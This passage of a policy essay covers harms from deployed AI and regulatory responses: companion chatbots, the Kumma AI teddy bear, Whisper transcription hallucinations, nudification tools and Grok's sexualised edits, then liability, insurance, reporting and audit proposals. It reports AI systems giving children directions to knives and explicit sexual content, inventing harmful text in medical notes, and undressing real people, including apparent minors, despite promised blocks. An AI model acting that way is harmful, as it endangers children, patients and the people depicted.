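The evidence was old by the time of publication. The incidents ran from January 2024 to May 2025, and the consultation closed in July 2025. Garcia's lawsuit fell within that period, but the Raine lawsuit, Character.AI's restriction and the new state laws came later. The incident analysis was also poorly suited to finding harm in low-risk systems, because staff set aside almost half the incidents as outside the Act or covered by other EU law, and examined in detail only the 30% or so that seemed close to a banned practice or to one of the eight high-risk areas. Companion chatbots were not among the concerns flagged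 in the analysis.

The Commission can add uses only within eight areas, none of which covers companionship, so more evidence wouldn't be enough on its own. A review of the areas is due by August 2028. The next annual assessment of the lists is due in 2026 and will be the first to cover the period in which most of the lawsuits began.

### A teddy bear with a language model

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. American toy safety rules cover choking, chemicals and other physical dangers, and children's privacy law covers the data a toy collects, but no rule governed what the bear could talk about.

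The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and other AI toys for its annual toy safety report, published on 13 November 2025. In longer conversations, Kumma said where to find knives and matches in a home and described sexual practices explicitly. PIRG did not report any injured children. Its evidence was the toy's behaviour, which anyone could check by buying one, and it didn't need to show that harm had followed.

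FoloToy suspended sales within about a day and announced a safety audit. OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models for breaking its usage policies. The bear was back on sale before the end of the month, after what FoloToy described as a week of review and testing. A week is enough time to block the topics that PIRG had published, but probably not to also find harmful answers to questions nobody had yet asked, especially since the faults appeared mostly after ten minutes or more of conversation.

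The bad publicity and the decision by OpenAI, the model provider, came within a day of each other, and either could have stopped sales. OpenAI's decision was probably more powerful, since the bear couldn't talk without a model. But OpenAI already had a rule against harming minors before PIRG's test and evidently hadn't enforced it against FoloToy. In December, PIRG tested more toys and found sexual content in a talking rabbit's answers too.

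Europe has since adopted a stricter toy safety regulation that requires manufacturers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health, but it applies only from August 2030.

### Sentences that no patient said

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Some of these tools rely on Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper sometimes adds words that nobody spoke.

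In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's speech-to-text system, Whisper, on more than 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful in themselves, such as descriptions of violence or of relationships that didn't exist. The errors were more common for speakers with aphasia and in recordings with long pauses.

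A small error rate adds up over a consultation. If the software splits ten minutes of speech into 60 segments and invents something in 1% of them, the notes have a 45% chance of containing at least one invention. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is still about 6%. Newer models may well make fewer errors than the version Koenecke and colleagues tested, and a quiet consulting room is easier to transcribe than their recordings. These figures don't measure how often an invention changes a patient's treatment, and there seems to be no good count of patients harmed.

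In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that 30,000 clinicians had used Nabla's tool, which ran on a version of OpenAI's Whisper, to transcribe an estimated seven million visits. Nabla deleted the audio for data protection, so a doctor who suspected an error couldn't check the recording. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper where accuracy is critical. Nabla said it knew of the problem and was working on it.

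Transcription software is generally outside the EU's high-risk class unless it also counts as a medical device, and American regulators mostly treat it as administrative software. The pressure has come from outside those rules. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, after alleging that its advertised error rate was likely inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it measures accuracy. The disclosure gives hospitals better information about the product, but its effect on the product itself is less direct.

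In 2025, NHS England, a large buyer that runs the English health service, went further and issued guidance on tools of this kind. It treats those that generate summaries as likely medical devices, asks hospitals and practices to assess their clinical safety, and expects clinicians to review every output. This still leaves the last check to a doctor who bought the tool to spend less time on notes. The text Whisper invents reads like ordinary sentences, so a doctor who skims the notes at the end of a long day may miss it.

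### Tools that undress people in photographs

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The software itself causes the harm, because producing the image is its function. Many countries had laws against sharing such images, but the EU's AI Act at first required only a disclosure that they were artificial.

Publicity led the developer of DeepNude, the first well-known tool for making fake nudes, to withdraw it in June 2019, within a day or so of an article about it, but copies kept circulating. In 2023, schoolboys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a different app to make fake nudes of more than 20 girls. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that make such images in August 2024. By July 2025, the publication Indicator had found 85 of these websites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, and estimated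 that they could be earning up to $36 million a year. Most relied on large technology companies for hosting, and more than half used Google's sign-in system.

Reputation can do little to restrain deployers of these systems, because their customers want the harm the systems do. Pressure works only through suppliers that care about their own reputations, such as the payment processors that cut off Civitai.

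A mainstream product has more to lose when its system causes harm. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs posted by others. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

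Reuters tested this promise a few weeks later. Its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, often saying that the person pictured hadn't agreed or would be humiliated. Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. Women who appear in such images have since sued, and a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

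On 7 May 2026, legislators then agreed to ban these systems as part of the deal that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Thirteen days later, the Commission published its review's finding of a "potential regulatory gap". It had concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation didn't apply, because the tools don't manipulate their victims into doing anything.

Since 2 December, the ban has applied to purpose-built tools and to general image tools whose providers leave out reasonable safeguards. For X and other large providers, blocking such images of people in the EU is now the legal minimum. The ban will be harder to enforce against anonymous websites and software that people have already downloaded.

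### Timing and victims

| Case | Who was harmed or at risk | What became public first | The company's main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Young users | A death and a lawsuit | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s 13 months later |
| ChatGPT | Young and adult users | A death and a lawsuit | Launched parental controls five weeks later |
| Kumma | Children given the toy | A consumer group's test | Suspended sales within about a day |
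| Medical transcription | Doctors' patients | Research and a press investigation | Kept the product, with promised improvements |
| Grok's images | Strangers in photographs | The images themselves | Announced a partial block about two weeks later |
| Nudification websites | Strangers in photographs | Years of press reports | Some closed and others replaced them |

Each change came after publicity, and Kumma is the only case in which the company acted before anyone had reported an injury. How quickly companies responded seems to depend less on how serious the harm was than on how easily an outsider could demonstrate it. A tester with $99 could reproduce Kumma's answers in an afternoon, and any user of X could see what Grok was producing. The effect of months of private conversation on a lonely teenager came to light only because a parent found the logs, and proof of harm from medical notes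 may no longer exist.

The response also depends on who the victims are. Children's deaths brought lawsuits, hearings and new state laws within about two years, although the children had paid little or nothing for the service. Parents could speak for them, and companies lost little by excluding them. Adults who used the same chatbots got less protection. OpenAI changed its model for everyone, but its parental controls don't help a 23-year-old. Patients and the women in the photographs had no dealings with the software companies, and most of the pressure on their behalf came from governments.

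These cases can't show how often companies act before harm occurs, because successful precautions rarely make the news and nobody can count the complaints they prevent. For example, Anthropic has required users of its Claude app to be 18 or over since the app launched, and Mattel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025, released no AI toy that year.

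## Can policy make private pressure more reliable?

Governments can make private pressure on deployers more reliable by giving victims, insurers and buyers better information, and by making sure firms can pay for the harm they cause. The main proposals work much better for injuries that someone notices and traces to an AI system than for harm that nobody traces, which is common with chatbots.

### Safe harbours

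A deployer that can't tell how much testing a court will expect may do too little, or waste money on unnecessary precautions. A *safe harbour* reduces this uncertainty by protecting a firm from some liability if it followed a recognised standard. American legislators often name the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the standard.

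Texas has had a shield of this kind since January 2026. Its AI law, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, bans a short list of uses, such as deploying a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under it, after giving the firm 60 days to correct the violation, and penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that a firm can't correct. A firm isn't liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing or someone else's feedback. If it discovers the violation through an internal review, it must also substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework to avoid liability.

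The shield gives a careless deployer almost no reason to improve. Most of the bans depend on intent, so a deployer doesn't break them, or need the shield, if its carelessness leads a chatbot to tell a customer to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner. The customer can still sue for negligence, and the shield doesn't cover that suit because it applies only to cases brought by the attorney general.

Colorado's legal defence for firms that follow standards was broader but never took effect. The state's 2024 AI act required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, a firm could defend itself if it had found and fixed the violation and otherwise complied with standards such as NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. After two years of complaints and delays, the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.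 It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's replacement law drops the affirmative defences and the exemption for small deployers, as the think tank FPF (2026) notes. It also drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the risk management programmes. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that firms lose less than it seems, because the new law imposes clearer duties, such as notifying people and offering human review of a decision. An affirmative defence is most useful where the law imposes an open-ended duty such as reasonable care.

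Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further than Texas and protect firms from product liability claims. Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations* that developers would have to test their systems and file a data sheet with the state's attorney general. Deployers would only have to adopt a risk management framework that draws on outside standards.

If a certificate shielded the hardware chain from damages, the chain would cut its care to the legal minimum, as it would with the flat-premium insurance in the earlier example, and the chance of an accident would rise from 5% to 6.7%. The chain would save about $24,000 a year overall, so it would pay up to that much for the paperwork needed to get the certificate. A firm can hold a management certificate and still lack basic safeguards, as the British survey of Cyber Essentials found.

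Supporters can reply that legislators should ask for more in return for the shield. Suppose the chain got it only by spending $69,000 a year on effective precautions, the best amount for society. Its total expected cost would be about $84,300 with the shield and $84,700 without it, so it would narrowly choose to qualify, and its accident probability would halve to 2.5%. This depends on legislators finding a standard that measures how the chatbot behaves. Even then, customers injured despite the precautions would lose their claim to compensation.

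Courts can also give weight to a firm's compliance with a standard without treating it as a complete defence. Fryc reports that when American courts decide on punitive damages, they favour firms that followed industry standards, unless those firms knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people. California adopted a similar position in September 2026. Under its new law, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

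### Clearer and stricter liability

Legislators could leave negligence law in place but define the care it requires. In the accident model, a chain facing a very wide range of possible standards, with half of all claims failing, spent $39,000 on precautions. If a statute set the standard at $69,000 of precautions, the chain would meet it even though half the claims still failed, because falling short would cost it about $85,000 in all. But no legislator knows the right level, and a list of required tests would soon be out of date. An agency that could revise the list would help more with keeping it current than with finding the right level.

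Under *no-fault* liability, a victim has to show that the system caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This would help a customer injured by the bleach advice, who could win without proving how much testing was reasonable. It would help less in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, where OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT was the cause.

American workers' compensation laws offer a precedent. In the 1910s, most states began requiring employers to compensate injured workers regardless of fault, usually at fixed rates, while workers gave up the right to sue. Injury rates later halved, but comparisons between states show mixed effects from the laws themselves. The economist James Chelius found in 1976 that the laws reduced deaths from machinery. Price Fishback found in 1987 that coal mine deaths rose under the laws, and suggested that supervising miners in scattered underground rooms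 cost employers more than compensating them. A deployer that can correct its chatbot resembles the factory owner, while one that rents a model it can't alter, for customers who follow its advice at home, is closer to the mine owner.

Suppose 60% of victims connected their losses to the chatbot, 80% of those people applied to a no-fault scheme because they wouldn't need a lawyer, and the scheme paid 60% of each applicant's losses. The hardware chain would then pay for about 29% of the harm, up from 20%. Taking lost sales into account as well, it would spend about $43,000 on care, and its accident probability would fall from 5% to 4.3%. The improvement is modest because victims who don't make the connection or don't apply still get nothing, whereas an employer usually learns of an accident on its own premises.

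Colorado's new law addresses another weakness, contracts that let one firm pass its losses to another. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the law voids any term that indemnifies a party for violating it and requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer. A vendor therefore can't make a small employer cover the vendor's violations, but it also can't promise to cover the employer's.

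### Compulsory insurance

Stricter liability has little effect on a firm that can't pay damages. Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money and make firms pay in advance for risks they could otherwise leave to others, as Texas's bonding rule did for oil drillers. It might also make firms more careful, but insurers' effect on safety is disputed. A flat premium gives a deployer no reason to exceed the legal minimum.

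The best-developed proposal, from Trout, would require a few large AI developers, but not ordinary deployers, to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialist insurer that they own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. He would pair this narrow mandate with no-fault liability, and he rejects a broad, shallow one.

The cost to small firms supports his caution. Suppose a florist's chatbot saves it $800 a year and does $100 of expected harm, and the cheapest insurance policy costs $900 because the insurer has to review every application. The florist would drop the chatbot, leaving the florist and its customers $700 worse off in total.

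Exempting small firms from an insurance mandate would defeat its purpose, since they are the least able to pay for the harm they cause. It would be better to base the mandate on how the AI is used. A start-up selling a companion app to teenagers could do serious harm, and because its customers can't see the risk, the market pressure that Trout relies on to limit product accidents is weak. But many insurers now exclude AI, and a mandate that took effect before they were willing to sell cover would amount to a ban on small companion apps.

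### Incident reporting

Courts, insurers and buyers need facts about accidents, and a single deployer has few to offer. If a typical shop's chatbot injured a customer once in 500 years, no shop would learn much from its own record. If 2,000 shops reported to one database, it would receive about four injury reports a year, and after three years it might show that nine of the twelve injuries involved mixed cleaning products. An insurer could then require a filter, a buyer could ask about it in a questionnaire, and a claimant's expert could testify that the danger was known.

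Trout and colleagues propose mandatory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary reporting of the rest. The mandatory scheme would resemble the US rule that listed companies must disclose serious cyberattacks. The voluntary one would be an anonymous database at NIST, modelled on the system through which pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses since 1976. NASA runs that system, so pilots don't report to their own regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers ask for a technical report on what went wrong before settling a major claim. Several members of the group work for insurers, which would benefit from the data.

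Existing law requires little of this from deployers of systems classified as low-risk:

- The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems.
- European data protection law requires firms to report breaches of personal data, usually within 72 hours, but a dangerous answer isn't a breach.
- Europe's general product safety law requires manufacturers to report accidents that kill or seriously injure people, though it is unclear whether a chatbot app counts as a product.
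- In Texas, the attorney general can demand a firm's performance measures and a description of its monitoring, but only after a consumer complains of a violation.
- From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

The California figure illustrates the main objection to reporting. A company that gets better at detecting distress will make more referrals and look worse than a rival that misses most cases. A lawyer might advise a company not to look for problems it would have to report.

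Legislators can reduce this effect by tying the reporting duty to events a firm can't avoid learning about, such as a lawsuit, a complaint of injury or a letter from a hospital. They can also require firms to state how many conversations their systems handled, so that outsiders can compare incident rates. And they can bar claimants from using the reports as evidence while still letting courts see the underlying chat logs. A company could then report without weakening its own legal position or the victim's.

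### Independent verification

Buyers learn of a danger from incident reports only after someone has been harmed. Independent verifiers could look for dangers earlier and tell buyers about those they can't see for themselves.

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*. A government would set the result it wanted, license private regulators, and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. For example, it might allow at most one dangerous answer per 100,000 questions about household chemicals and let the private regulators compete to find the cheapest reliable way to check. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version for AI developers. A developer certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over what other people did with its models, unless the developer had been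 reckless or deceitful. The government could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, rely more on voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups write together, as they did for the internet. They concede that such standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the process. They reply that critics should compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, which has its own faults, and that governments can support better procedures. The argument is strongest for technical standards, which firms need to make their products work together. A shop gains no such benefit from following a standard for safe chatbot answers.

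When companies choose their own verifier, verifiers may compete by being lenient. If two verifiers each charge $20,000, but one fails 30% of applicants and the other fails 5%, a firm whose chatbot might fail will choose the second. TRUSTe's privacy seal had this weakness. A government can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but where the harm is rare, it may take years to discover that the verifier is lenient.

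An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that policy can make private audits more reliable by changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly moved some plants to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team check some of their readings. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the plants reduced their pollution. A chatbot's advice is harder to measure than pollution, but auditors hired and paid by AI deployers would face the same incentive problem.

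California's new law adopts part of this remedy. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, with procedures to suspend those that have conflicts of interest or make false statements. Clients may pay verifiers market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Clients still choose their verifiers, so a strict one could lose repeat business. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law will require AI auditors who check compliance with state law to register from 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they could widen differences between jurisdictions while national and international standards are still developing.

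Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, and the law states that no deployer has to hire a verifier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes an earlier draft of the law, describes legislators' repeated attempts to go further. For example, an early version of California's companion chatbot law required regular independent audits and a public summary of the results, but the final version did not. The analysis also quotes business groups that called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The register and the criteria may help build that industry, which would weaken one objection to compulsory audits. Until then, the deployers most likely to volunteer are those with large customers to impress, which companion apps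 don't have.

### Moving a use into the high-risk class

The most direct response to a harmful use is to regulate it. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission add a use to the high-risk list on its own, through a delegated act, unless Parliament or the member states block it. The use must pose a risk at least as great as the uses already on the list. The Commission has to weigh the harm so far, how much people depend on the system, whether its effects are reversible, and its benefits.

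This power covers only the list's eight areas, so the Commission could add a type of chatbot tutor used in schools, but not the same chatbot sold as a friend. Article 112 requires a review of the areas by 2028, but that review could only lead to a proposal for new legislation, and the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. Legislators can act faster when an amendment is already under way. For example, the ban on nudification tools began to apply about a year after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus.

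Legislators could let the Commission add areas, as well as uses, to the list. Companies would object that officials could then impose heavy duties on almost any product, and that nobody could plan around the list. A time limit would partly address this objection. For example, an addition could lapse after two years unless Parliament and the member states confirmed it. The Commission would still need evidence to support additions, and its first review found little about companion chatbots.

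It may also make sense to leave low-risk uses to general law. If 50,000 shops ran customer service chatbots, and high-risk duties cost each shop €8,000 a year while preventing €500 of harm, the rule would cost €400 million a year to prevent €25 million of harm. High-risk requirements, such as those on data quality and documentation, also wouldn't necessarily stop a chatbot from encouraging a lonely user to talk to nobody else.

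Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, follows this reasoning. It excludes low-stakes processes such as customer service triage. It also excludes chatbots that answer questions, as long as nobody markets or configures them for important decisions about people and a usage policy forbids using them that way. This leaves out many harmful conversations, but the state passed a separate law on conversational AI the same year. Together, the two laws are narrower than a single high-risk class and easier to fit to a particular harm.

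Even narrow rules have costs that governments often fail to measure. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado has published no estimate of what either law will cost businesses. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Chamber wants at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The state has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber is right to ask for an estimate, but the estimate would also need to include the harm the rules prevent. For chatbots, that requires incident data that nobody yet collects.
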